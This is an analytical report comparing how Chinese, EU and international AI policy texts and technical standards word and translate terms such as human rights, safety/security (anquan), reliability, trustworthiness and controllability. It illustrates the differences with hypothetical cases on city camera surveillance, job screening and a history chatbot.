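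The mistake changes which policies the premise can justify. A government can justify additional cameras more easily as a way to protect society from terrorists than as a way to protect pensions.

### "Human rights" and "the rights and interests of humanity"

The ordinary Chinese term for human rights, 人权, has been in China's constitution since 2004, but none of the four texts in China's submission uses it. The Initiative refers instead to people's 权益, which combines the words for rights (权利) and interests (利益).

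Quanyi (权益) isn't necessarily weaker than "rights". The term appears in the title of China's consumer protection law, which lets customers sue over faulty products. Official translators also treat it as close to "rights", since they translate it as both "rights" and "rights and interests".

| Text | Chinese | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative (2023) | 人类权益 | rights and interests of humanity |
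| Initiative (2023) | 各群体合法权益 | legitimate rights and interests of various groups |
| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan (2024) | 妇女和儿童数字和智能权益 | digital and AI rights of women and children |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | 妇女儿童的数字和智能权益 | digital and intelligent rights and interests of women and children |

The larger difference is in who holds the rights and whether they are listed. Human rights are listed in the Universal Declaration and in treaties, and each person has all of them. There is no list of 人类权益 (the rights and interests of humanity), which belong to humankind (人类). A woman whom the police follow without reason can complain that they violated her right to privacy, but she would have trouble arguing that they violated the rights and interests of humanity.

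The Chinese Initiative uses the plain word for rights, 权利, twice, both times in reference to countries, which it says should have equal rights to develop, use and govern AI. Individuals appear in a later proposal on personal privacy (个人隐私), which opposes theft, leaks and other "illegal" collection of personal information. This proposal does not clearly cover surveillance that a country's own law permits.

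One defence of the wording is that the Initiative deals with relations between states, and that some dangers of AI threaten humankind as a whole. A pandemic that starts with an AI-designed virus would harm human interests on a scale that a list of individual rights describes poorly. But the drafters could have used both terms. The Chinese version of UN resolution 78/265 uses 人权 (human rights) throughout.

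### Two English phrases, one Chinese phrase

In UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, the merger goes the other way, from English into Chinese. The clause that defines safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems calls them "human-centric" and ends with a reminder to promote human rights for all "while keeping the human person at the centre". The Chinese version uses 以人为本 for both phrases.

"Human person" sounds odd in everyday English, but it is the standard phrase for the individual in human rights texts, including the UN Charter, which affirms the "dignity and worth of the human person". The English clause therefore moves from a general quality of AI systems to the single person they affect, while the Chinese repeats the same wording.

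The second 以人为本 follows the verb 坚持 ("uphold"), and together they form the Party's six-character formula of 2003. Chinese readers of the American-led resolution will therefore recognise a slogan from Hu Jintao's time. The concern for individuals is still clear, though, because the text just before it refers to everyone's 人权和基本自由 ("human rights and fundamental freedoms"). The surrounding text in the Initiative does not make this clear.

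### The Chinese behind "in service of humanity"

The 2025 Action Plan doesn't use yi ren wei ben. Its list of principles begins with 向善为民, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translates as promoting AI "for good and in service of humanity". The last two characters, 为民, mean "for the people", and the word for "people" is min, which Li contrasts with rulers and the state.

Wei min has a long political history. Li quotes the philosopher Xunzi, who wrote in the third century BC that Heaven sets up rulers for the people's sake, and cites a modern Party slogan about using power for the people. Both distinguish those who govern from those who benefit. The English term "humanity" doesn't imply a ruler or a nationality, so it is broader and less political.

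The Chinese plan does use 人类 ("humanity") a few lines earlier, in its first paragraph, where it calls AI a public good that can benefit humanity. The UN also used 人类 when it translated the title of its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity* as *治理人工智能，助力造福人类*. Sinocism (2025), an independent newsletter on China, was closer to the Chinese with "benefiting people", though it left out 向善 ("towards good"). The UN's Spanish version has *al servicio de la humanidad*, which follows the official English.

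Rhythm is a more likely reason for this wording than a deliberate move from humankind to the Party's "people". The plan lists six principles of four characters each. The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 used eight characters for the same two ideas (以人为本、智能向善), and 向善为民 fits them into four.

### A city that watches everyone

Suppose a city of a million people installs AI cameras that recognise every face and track everyone through the streets. Robberies fall from 2,000 to 1,200 a year, and the police use the recordings only to fight crime.

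On the collective reading, the city compares the total benefit with the total loss of privacy. There are 800 fewer victims and people feel safer at night, while each resident gives up a little privacy. This is a respectable argument, and many residents would probably accept it.

The harms can still outweigh the benefits. If the system checks a million faces a day against a list of wanted people and makes one false match per 100,000 checks, it will flag 10 innocent people a day, or 3,650 a year, which is more than four for every robbery it prevents. The *Guanzi* suggests another harm. As Qi recounts, it recommends a forum where subjects can criticise the government, so that the ruler learns what people hate. Residents who know that cameras follow them to such a forum may stay at home, and the city then loses information it needs to keep their support.

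The collective reading gives grounds to reject the system only if the losses outweigh the gains. A man whom the police stop every week because he looks like a burglar has no further argument under this reading once the city has counted the harm to him and judged that the gains outweigh it. If "the people" has its older meaning, the city may not count some residents at all, because officials have classed them as enemies. Yi ren wei ben is better in this respect because it covers every human being, including burglars. The two Chinese phrases that English merges could therefore lead to different answers.

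On the individual reading, the city must justify following each of the hundreds of thousands of residents whom nobody suspects of anything. It may be able to, because robbery victims are also individuals with rights, and the state has a duty to protect them. The test is whether a narrower measure would be enough. If cameras on the ten most dangerous streets would bring robberies down to 1,300, watching the rest of the city would prevent only another 100, and the city must justify the wider surveillance by those 100 rather than by all 800.

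EU law would not allow the city's system. In 2014 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that made companies store records of practically everyone's phone calls and internet use, even though its purpose was to fight serious crime. The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, stopping an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. These exceptions let police search for particular people, but not identify everyone all day in case somebody commits a robbery.

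China's Personal Information Protection Law also requires cameras and face recognition equipment in public places to be necessary for public security (公共安全) and marked with clear signs. A court could read "necessary" strictly. But the required purpose is a collective good, and the law does not list which searches are permitted, so the city's case is much easier to make.

The international texts help the residents less. Under the Initiative, officials could cite the safety of society and residents could cite the rights and interests of humanity, and the clause would not settle the dispute. Resolution 78/265 is more useful to them because the General Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights. The resolution isn't binding, and "undue" leaves room for argument, but the protection is the same in Chinese and English.

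### Individual and collective strands in both traditions

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that compares official AI documents, contrasts a rights-based EU model with a "state-centric" Chinese one. It is weak evidence that Europe protects the individual and China the collective. Du lists the difference between individual liberties and "societal good" among the problems to study, before presenting any results. The main figure for China, that binding legislation makes up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches, does not measure whom the legislation serves.

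Both traditions contain both ideas. Li points out that Mencius and Xunzi each said a good ruler would not kill one innocent person even to gain the whole realm. Germany's Constitutional Court reached a similar position in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects. Modern China also has individual protections. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that had switched to face recognition at its gates, and the courts ordered the park to delete his facial data. Meanwhile, the EU lets governments limit most rights in the general interest and excludes national security from the AI Act.

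*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne, 2022) compares the EU's 2019 guidelines with China's governance principles of the same year. It warns that similar-looking principles can have different meanings and goals because they come from different philosophical and political backgrounds. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-Cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) is more hopeful. It argues that people usually underestimate how much mistrust between cultures comes from misunderstandings rather than fundamental disagreements, and that countries can agree on practical steps without sharing the theory behind them.

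A European and a Chinese ethicist could easily agree that 3,650 wrongful stops a year from the city's cameras are too many, and ask for a more accurate system. Their agreement about errors might hide a disagreement over whether the system should exist even if it made no mistakes.

Institutions probably explain more here than philosophy does. A European who objects to the cameras can ask a court to set aside the law that permits them. Chinese courts can order a wildlife park to delete a photograph, but they can't annul a statute for violating the constitution. Li similarly argues that the classical tradition valued the people highly but had no idea of government by the people. Li thinks modern China should add it, with citizens electing those in power and holding them in check.

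China's newest text on the subject leaves this to each government. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the plan, released in Shanghai in July 2026, calls on countries to act "in light of their national conditions". A government could claim to follow that advice whether it conducts mass surveillance or bans it.

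## How technical standards define these words

Engineers who write technical standards usually have to define their terms, while diplomats can call AI "reliable" or "trustworthy" without explaining either word. The definitions are meant to let a buyer and a supplier in different countries test a product against the same requirement. If Chinese, European and international standards used the same definitions, translators' choices would matter much less.

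Technical standards define these words more consistently than the policy texts do, especially "reliable" and "controllable". But standards committees have defined some English words in several ways, and the definitions often do not specify whose intentions or expectations count.

### The international definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its basic vocabulary is ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022. The definitions below are from the committee's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working document from about the same time that collects terms from the committee's standards and reports.

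| Term | Definition | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Trustworthiness | "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way" | ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Controllability | A person or another external agent can intervene in how the AI system works | ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Safety | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | Technical report 24028 |
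| Safety | The expectation that, under defined conditions, a system won't endanger life, health, property or the environment | Technical report 29119-11 |
| Security | Protection of information and data, so that people and other systems have only the access that suits their authorisation | Technical report 24028 |

The vocabulary was weakest on "safety" and "security", the two words that cause translators the most trouble. The matrix's only definitions of them come from 2020 technical reports, which the working group marked as early versions that have since been deprecated.

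Neither definition of safety mentions accidents. A risk can be intolerable whether it comes from a loose bolt or a saboteur, so "safety" here is closer to the Chinese anquan (安全) than to engineers' usual sense of the word, which covers accidents but not attacks. The definition of security is narrower than the word's everyday English meaning. A chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas could still be secure in this sense, because nobody has obtained data without permission.

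ISO/IEC 22989 defines trustworthiness as meeting stakeholders' expectations in a way that somebody can check, which doesn't require goodwill. A note gives examples of what stakeholders may expect, including reliability, safety, security and transparency, but not controllability. *Trustworthiness* (2022), a broader ISO/IEC vocabulary from the same year, has the same definition but includes controllability in its list. The lists don't conflict, because both are only examples, but a company could cite either one to show that its idea of trustworthiness is the standard one. The broader vocabulary's introduction also explains that it keeps several definitions of some characteristics for different fields. Reliability, for example, has one meaning for systems in general and another for cybersecurity.

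SC 42 published a separate specification on controllability, ISO/IEC TS 8200, in 2024. Chinese policy texts use "controllable" so often that China may seem a likely proposer, but the public catalogue entries don't name the country that proposed the specification or the people who edited it. An early draft took its definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989.

### China's AI vocabulary

China's terminology standard for AI is *GB/T 41867-2022*, where "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard. It came out in October 2022 and took effect on 1 May 2023, according to a glossary by Tsinghua CISS. The standard gives an English equivalent beside each Chinese term.

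| English | GB/T 41867-2022 | Departure from ISO/IEC 22989 | Departure from Chinese policy texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 可靠性 | Little or none | None |
| Trustworthiness | 可信赖 | Little or none | TC260 and President Xi use 可信; the UN's translators use 值得信赖 |
| Controllability | 可控性 | Little or none | Policy texts also use the word for control of supply |

The Chinese definitions closely follow the international ones, so a Chinese engineer and a German engineer discussing whether a system is controllable should understand each other if both use the standards' definitions. Neither the Chinese nor the international definition of "controllable" covers supply control.

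The entry for trustworthiness is less useful to a translator, because it doesn't settle how to translate the 可信 of newer policy documents.

Some Chinese standards separate safety from security. The national standard on software quality, GB/T 25000.10, calls security 信息安全性 ("information security"), and the guide for drafting safety standards, GB/T 20002.4, uses 安全 alone to mean freedom from unacceptable risk. TC260 doesn't follow this division in its rules for chatbots. Their title combines 网络安全技术 ("cybersecurity technology") with 安全基本要求 ("basic safety requirements"), although most of the required test questions concern neither hacking nor injury.

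Translation can also blur the distinction ISO makes between trustworthiness and reliability. ISO's own French title for its *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) uses *fiabilité*, the ordinary French word for reliability, for "trustworthiness". A French engineer who searches for *fiabilité* will therefore find documents on both properties. The French version of the AI Act uses *digne de confiance* ("worthy of trust") instead. The Korean edition of the ISO overview uses 신뢰성, which is also what reliability engineers call their subject.

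### Where China's guidelines put safety

On 2 July 2024, China published guidelines for building a system of national AI standards. CSET (2025) explains that they govern how China drafts standards for AI technology and its uses, at home and in international bodies, and that the previous comparable policy dates from 2020.

The guidelines divide AI standards into seven groups:

1. common foundations, including terminology and testing
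2. supporting resources, such as data and computing power
3. key technologies
4. products and services
5. uses in manufacturing
6. uses in other industries
7. safety and governance (安全/治理)

The last group has two parts, safety and governance. Safety covers the security of data, algorithms and networks, as well as the labelling of AI-generated content. Governance includes reliability, robustness, fairness and explainability. "Trustworthy" and "controllable" have no headings of their own.

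In the 2020 guidelines, the corresponding group was "safety/ethics" (安全/伦理). Ethics is now one part of governance. These groups are a way of filing standards, so safety's last place on the list and the new heading are weak evidence of how much officials care about safety or ethics. But the filing does affect comparisons between countries. A European who asks for China's AI safety standards and receives only those filed under 安全 will get rules on content labels and miss the ones on reliability.

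The standards themselves can also be hard to get. CSET reports that Chinese authorities often wait months before publishing the full text of new safety standards for generative AI. As of December 2025, it had not found public copies of two that had been final since April. International and European standards are available sooner, but usually only to people who pay for them.

### The EU's supporting standards

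The AI Act states what a high-risk system must achieve, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these through a joint committee, JTC 21, at the European Commission's request. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will check whether each finished standard accurately reflects the Act before it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. A company that follows a standard referenced there gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls such standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

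By late 2026 the EU had only one harmonised standard, on quality management, and a series of drafts. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first reference to a harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 19 October.

| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published; reference in the Official Journal |
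| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness framework: logging | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness framework: transparency | In preparation; German draft planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Trustworthiness framework: human oversight | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 (planned) | Trustworthiness framework: accuracy | Work began on 4 August 2026 |

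The clause on terms in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of Part 1, defines "harm", "hazard" and "event", but not "trustworthiness", "reliability" or "controllability". The original plan, still described on the German standards body's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, was for Part 1 to provide terminology and general requirements on the "foundational aspects and characteristics of trustworthiness". An entry from the Serbian standards body, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, shows that Part 1 was also to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. JTC 21 has since given each of these subjects its own part, and Part 1 is now about logging, meaning the records a system keeps of what it does.

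Neither the Act nor this part of the trustworthiness framework defines "trustworthy", although the EU favours the word. The omission may be sensible, because the Act sets no test for trustworthiness as such, only for matters like logging and accuracy, and a provider can demonstrate that its system keeps logs. JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of key terms. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it will be purely informative and won't give anyone a presumption of conformity.

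The drafting has been hurried. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the committee could skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the comment round went well. The committee would address any comments in the next version, so a poor definition could stay in the published standard even if someone had pointed it out. Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the committee chooses its wording. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency in how these standards develop.

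### Which ISO definitions the EU drafts keep

Europe adopted the whole international vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, as a European standard in June 2023, according to the British edition, BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023). The later drafts for the AI Act use it more selectively. The table draws on the quality management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), and the logging draft.

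| Term | ISO definition | EU drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning model, training, prediction | As in ISO/IEC 22989 | Adopted unchanged |
| AI system | Works towards objectives that humans define | Replaced by the Act's definition, which allows "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Quality | How far something meets requirements, including customers' expectations | Narrowed to regulatory requirements |
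| Harm | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment | Altered to include interference with fundamental rights |
| Safety | Freedom from intolerable risk | Altered to protection from harm caused by using the AI system |
| Risk | "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | Replaced by the probability and severity of harm |

JTC 21 kept ISO's definitions for technical matters and changed them where the Act has its own definition or a different aim. This is expected, because the Commission won't list a standard that contradicts the law. JTC 21 explains even small changes. For example, the Act says that AI systems "may" adapt after deployment, and the drafts change this to "can" because "may" in a standard gives permission.

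The meaning of "quality" has probably changed the most. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it now means compliance with the whole Act. A program that is slow, unattractive and unpopular with customers could therefore have excellent quality if it complies with the Act.

The EU definitions are also still changing. In October 2025, the quality draft counted damage to property or the environment as harm in its own right. The logging draft of May 2026 counts such damage only if it can injure people or interfere with their rights. This brings "harm" closer to the Act's rules on risk management, which concern health, safety and fundamental rights, but it also meant that in 2026 two drafts from the same committee defined the word differently.

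The EU's counterpart to controllability is human oversight. The table of contents of Part 3, published by DIN, lists four things the responsible person must be able to do: disregard an output, override it, reverse it, and bring the system to a safe state. ISO's definition of controllability is looser because the "external agent" who intervenes need not be human. If one AI system can shut down another, the second is controllable under ISO/IEC 22989, but Article 14 would still require a provider to arrange for a person to oversee it.

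### Two definitions of risk

ISO/IEC 22989 takes its definition of risk, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", from ISO 31000, a general standard on managing risk. That effect can be good or bad, so the possibility that a product will sell far better than expected is also a risk. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so it covers only harmful outcomes.

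ISO uses both ideas, and has sometimes mixed them. The 2020 technical report took its definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", from ISO's guide for safety standards, where risk means the probability and severity of harm. But it took its definition of "risk" from ISO 31000. Read literally, the report implies that a company has a safety problem if it is intolerably likely to miss its sales target. Engineers would not read it that way, but the meaning changed entirely within English, without any translation.

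Suppose a company sells a program that screens job applications, and is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The program assesses 100,000 people a year and wrongly rejects 500 of them. Few of those 500 will find out, so the company's lawyers expect two lawsuits, costing €30,000 in total. Fixing the program would cost €400,000. If the company's objectives are purely commercial, it can reasonably record this as a small risk and do nothing.

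Under the AI Act, the company has to start with harm to the 500 applicants, and its own losses from rejecting them don't count as risk. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the EU draft on the subject, states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The company therefore can't just hand over its ISO risk register. It also needs an analysis of harm to applicants, including harm that would never affect its profits.

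The difference is smaller for a conscientious company. ISO 31000 allows a business to make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of how AI systems may affect individuals and society. Such a company may already have most of the evidence it needs. The EU draft also leaves the company a good deal of freedom, because it requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels.

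An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, and neither does the "EN" in front of a standard's number. Europe adopted ISO's guidance on AI risk as EN ISO/IEC 23894, according to Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2024), but the first standard referenced under the Act was EN 18286. A company may use other standards, but the draft of EN 18286 then requires it to document why its measures are enough and to give objective evidence for each legal requirement.

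Following EN 18286 isn't enough either. In the 2025 draft, the presumption for risk management applies only if the company also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9 of the Act. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from July, lists the standard for that article as still a draft. The EN 18286 draft also uses "risk" in both senses. It defines the word by harm, then tells providers to consider risks to the quality management system itself, with a note warning them not to confuse the two.

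SESEC reports that China's guidance, TC260's Framework 2.0, grades risk by where people apply the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Where and how widely people use the AI both relate to how much harm is possible. The intelligence factor could give a very capable system a high risk grade before anyone has identified a particular harm, which neither the Act's definition nor ISO's does directly.

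### A chatbot that leaves out a strike

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about a country's history. It is accurate on most subjects, but the government would prefer people to forget a general strike. Whenever somebody asks about the year of the strike, the chatbot gives the same answer, word for word. It describes the harvest and the opening of a railway, and doesn't mention that anything has been left out.

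| | ISO/IEC 22989 and GB/T 41867-2022 | EU Act and supporting drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable? | Yes, if the company intended the omission | The nearest term is "performance", which depends on the purpose the company states |
| Trustworthy? | Depends on whose expectations count | No definition; the omission may be a harm |
| Controllable? | Yes, if the company can change the filter | The nearest requirement is human oversight, if the system is high-risk |

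The chatbot is reliable under the ISO and Chinese definitions because its behaviour is consistent and intended. Its answers need to be true only if the company intended them to be. If poor training data had caused the omission without the company intending it, the same answers would be unreliable. The EU's definition of performance is a little harder to satisfy, because a system's intended purpose includes what the provider promises in its advertising. The chatbot would not meet that definition if the company advertised "the complete history of our country".

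The ISO definition helps least with trustworthiness. The government expects silence about the strike and can verify it with a list of test questions. A pupil expects to learn what happened that year, but she can't tell that the answer is incomplete unless she already knows about the strike. Both are stakeholders, and the definition doesn't rank them. The Chinese standard doesn't either, so a more careful translation would not help the pupil.

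She has a stronger argument under the EU logging draft, which counts interference with fundamental rights as harm whether or not the person is aware of it. The EU Charter protects the freedom to receive information, though a lawyer could still dispute whether a private company's omission interferes with that right. An ordinary history chatbot probably isn't high-risk, in which case the company wouldn't have to follow these standards.

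The chatbot is controllable under the ISO and Chinese definitions, since an engineer at the company can add the strike to its answers or remove the railway from them. The pupil can do neither, but the definitions require only that somebody can intervene. Human oversight under the EU draft would require a designated person who can override an answer. That person would need to know about the strike, and the company would have to let them mention it.

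## What translators do with the ambiguous terms

The definitions in technical standards help translators with "reliable" and "controllable", but less with anquan (安全), which Chinese standards use for both safety and security. A translator working into English can choose one of the two words, write "safety/security", keep the Chinese word in pinyin, or add a note. Few translators explain their choice, but Georgetown's CSET does in its translations of China's standard for generative AI services.

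### The title of the generative AI standard

CSET replaced the English title that TC260 supplied for the standard. In a note to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), its translation of the final version, CSET explains that anquan can mean either "safety" or "security". It chose "safety" in most places because the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. CSET's translation of the February 2024 version has the same note.

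Other publishers chose different English titles. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, uses "Security" in its English title for the final standard. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, uses a slash in its English title for the draft.

| Publisher | English title |
|---|---|
| TC260 | Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service |
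| CSET | Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services |
| Digital Policy Alert | Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services |
| *Chinese AISI Counterparts* | Basic Requirements for the Safety/Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services |

CSET's note is useful because it gives readers both the official title and the reason for changing it, so they can disagree. The reason is only partly convincing. In its introduction to the 2024 draft, CSET wrote that the standard primarily aims to stop AI from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable. A chatbot that criticises the Party is an unforeseen problem for the company running it, which supports "safety". But users may also coax out the criticism on purpose, and providers have to refuse questions that obviously try to do this, which is protection against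 deliberate abuse and supports "security". Neither title would lead an English reader to expect a list of forbidden political content.

CSET also finds it hard to be consistent. In the body of the standard, it sensibly uses "security" for software vulnerabilities and audits. But in one sentence of the introduction, it calls a companion standard on data annotation "Safety Specifications" and another on training data "Security Specifications". The Chinese titles of both drafts, which CSET lists in its overview of these translations, end in the same words, 安全规范. Six months earlier, in November 2025, CSET had translated the title of the training data draft as "Safety Specifications". A reader with only the English could easily think China had turned a safety standard into a security standard.

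China's official English has not moved uniformly towards "safety". TC260 used "security" in the English title of the February 2024 document, "Safety" for its governance framework that September, and "security" again for the final standard in April 2025. It may simply have kept the standard's old English title through each revision.

### One word, a slash or pinyin

*Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), Stanford DigiChina's translation of a paper by CAICT, uses the word "security" almost throughout. This lets readers see that the Chinese writers treat many problems as one subject, but it makes some sentences sound odd. For example, the paper cites Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids robots to injure people, as an early attempt to make AI "more secure". It also lists unemployment caused by AI as a "societal security" risk.

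DigiChina's translators sometimes departed from "security". They wrote "safety supervision pilots" for trials in areas such as self-driving cars, and used both "public security" and "public safety". They didn't explain these choices, although they did flag a different term, translating one heading as "Indigenous [or 'Independent'] Innovation". They could have added a similar two-word bracket after the first "security".

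The slash, which Sheehan uses for unclear cases, reflects the ambiguity more accurately but leaves readers to work out the meaning. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* uses the slash in titles it translates itself, but keeps "AI Safety Governance Framework" because TC260 chose that English name. The rule is sensible but can produce clumsy results. One translated headline in the survey refers to a "Safety/Security Benchmark Test of the AI Safety Benchmark", where the second "Safety" was already in English in the original.

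Translators can avoid choosing an English word by keeping the pinyin. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a chapter by linguists that compares the English, German and Chinese words, does this. It explains each meaning in a small set of very simple words, chosen because they are thought to exist in every language. Keeping the pinyin suits a study of one word, but a policy translation full of "anquan" would be little use to somebody who doesn't know Chinese. It could also make an everyday word seem like a mysterious doctrine.

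A dictionary can keep the familiar English word and explain how Chinese officials use it. Decoding China (2025), by a group of China specialists, does this for political terms, including "Security" and "People-centred". The entry on security is four pages long, too long for a translator's footnote.

### A proposal to change the Chinese

Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, wants Chinese writers to remove the ambiguity themselves. In *Not All anquan Is the Same* (2026), Zhao proposes that engineers and academics use 安全 (anquan) only for "safety" and 安保 (anbao) for "security". AI safety would remain 人工智能安全, and AI security would become 人工智能安保. Laws and standards would keep their official names, but writers could add in brackets that they call the field anbao in their own paper.

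Zhao argues that using the single word anquan for both safety and security causes practical mistakes. Suppose a carmaker claims that its self-driving system has a countermeasure for every hazard it has identified. An attacker could undermine that claim with a fake software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review papers describe every problem as an anquan problem, the reviewers may check the list of hazards and never ask how the company verifies its updates. The single word also makes it hard to translate "security-informed safety", an English term for safety analysis that takes attackers into account. In Chinese it becomes 安全知悉的安全, roughly "safety-informed safety".

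Zhao thinks the strongest objection is that existing usage is too entrenched to change. Zhao proposes starting with new papers and textbooks, and letting the new usage die out if nobody finds it helpful. Others object that anbao sounds like guarding buildings, and Zhao replies that "firewall" was once a building term too.

The proposal would make translation into English easier if everyone followed it. During a long transition, it could make translation harder, because a translator would have to find out whether each author used 安全 in the old sense or the new one. Even Zhao is inconsistent, using the new term for cybersecurity (网络安保) and then the old one (网络安全) in one Chinese sentence about a standard for road vehicles.

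### Competing translations of the Action Plan

The 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan already had an official English version, but several organisations published or prepared their own. Their translations of its title differ:

- **China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs:** Global AI Governance Action Plan
- **Sinocism's translation:** Global Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence Governance
- **China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force:** China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence
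- **ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025):** Action Plan for Global AI Governance

In the Chinese title (人工智能全球治理行动计划), "global" modifies "governance". The Air Force institute's translation keeps this, while Sinocism's applies "global" to the plan. The difference is unlikely to make anyone misunderstand the policy, but a search for one exact title will miss the others. ANSI, the American standards body, requires a member login to read its translation, so non-members can't compare it.

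The translations differ more on the plan's opening sentence. In the Chinese text that Sinocism prints beside its translation, AI "can also be" (也可以是) an international public good, which Sinocism translates as "can also serve as". The official English drops the "can" and states as fact that AI is "an international public good that benefits humanity". The Air Force institute's translation also drops the "can". Its opening lines match those in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which uses the phrase "benefits mankind".

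The Air Force institute translates Chinese documents to help people who don't know Mandarin understand Chinese thinking. For that purpose, the missing "can" matters more than the title's word order. A government could argue against export restrictions by calling AI a public good, but saying that AI "can also be" a public good leaves open what would make it one.

Two translators would be unlikely to produce identical lines, so it may be that one text was copied from the other, or that both come from the same machine translation. Digital Watch's version also includes a web page's time stamp and source line, which is consistent with an automatic translation of the page. This evidence isn't enough to judge how well machine translation handles anquan or kekao.

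For the ambiguous terms, the official English and Sinocism differ even within the plan's first two paragraphs.

| Chinese | Official English | Sinocism |
|---|---|---|
| 确保其发展的安全性 | ensuring its safety | ensuring its development is safe |
| 安全和可靠的数字和智能未来 | safe, and secure digital and intelligent future | secure, and trustworthy digital and intelligent future |
| 安全可控 | ensuring safety and controllability | ensuring security and control |

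In the first row, Sinocism is closer to the Chinese, which requires AI's development to be safe, whereas the official English applies this requirement to AI itself. In the second row, the plan borrows the UN's Chinese wording, which the official translators recognised and Sinocism did not. Sinocism also translates 可靠 as "reliable" in one sentence and "trustworthy" in the next, so English readers see two qualities where the Chinese has one.

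The choice of translation in the last row could affect how a suspicious reader judges the plan. The same four characters can be translated as "security and control", which sounds like police policy, or as "safety and controllability", which sounds like an engineering specification. Sinocism doesn't explain its choices beside the text, but it prints the Chinese so readers who know the language can check them.

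### What happens to the choice afterwards

Later users tend to copy the translator's word and omit the explanation. AGORA, the database of AI policy documents, adopted CSET's "Safety" title for the February 2024 version of the generative AI standard. According to AGORA, its copy may omit translators' notes, so a researcher who finds the document there may not learn that TC260's own title uses "security".

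How databases classify a document can add to the confusion. Digital Policy Alert classes the final standard as "cybersecurity regulation", which is defensible because the Chinese title begins with "cybersecurity technology". But somebody counting China's AI safety rules would probably include the standard if they used AGORA and could miss it if they used Digital Policy Alert. *China Daily* caused similar confusion when it described TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework as a framework on AI security.

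There is no clear case of an analyst basing a policy conclusion on a translator's word choice alone. The closest is the dispute over whether Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) criticises Western observers, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, for assuming too much agreement. Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

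Colville doesn't show that a translation misled any of them, and Sheehan, whom he also criticises, works from the Chinese. The word "safety" arguably helps Colville's own argument more. He writes that China designed the generative AI standard "in the name of 'AI safety'" while using it to control information. This is less striking if the standard is called by its official English title, since few people would be surprised that a Chinese security standard protects the state. However, his conclusion about what regulators demand rests on the standard's contents, not its title.

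### Glossaries

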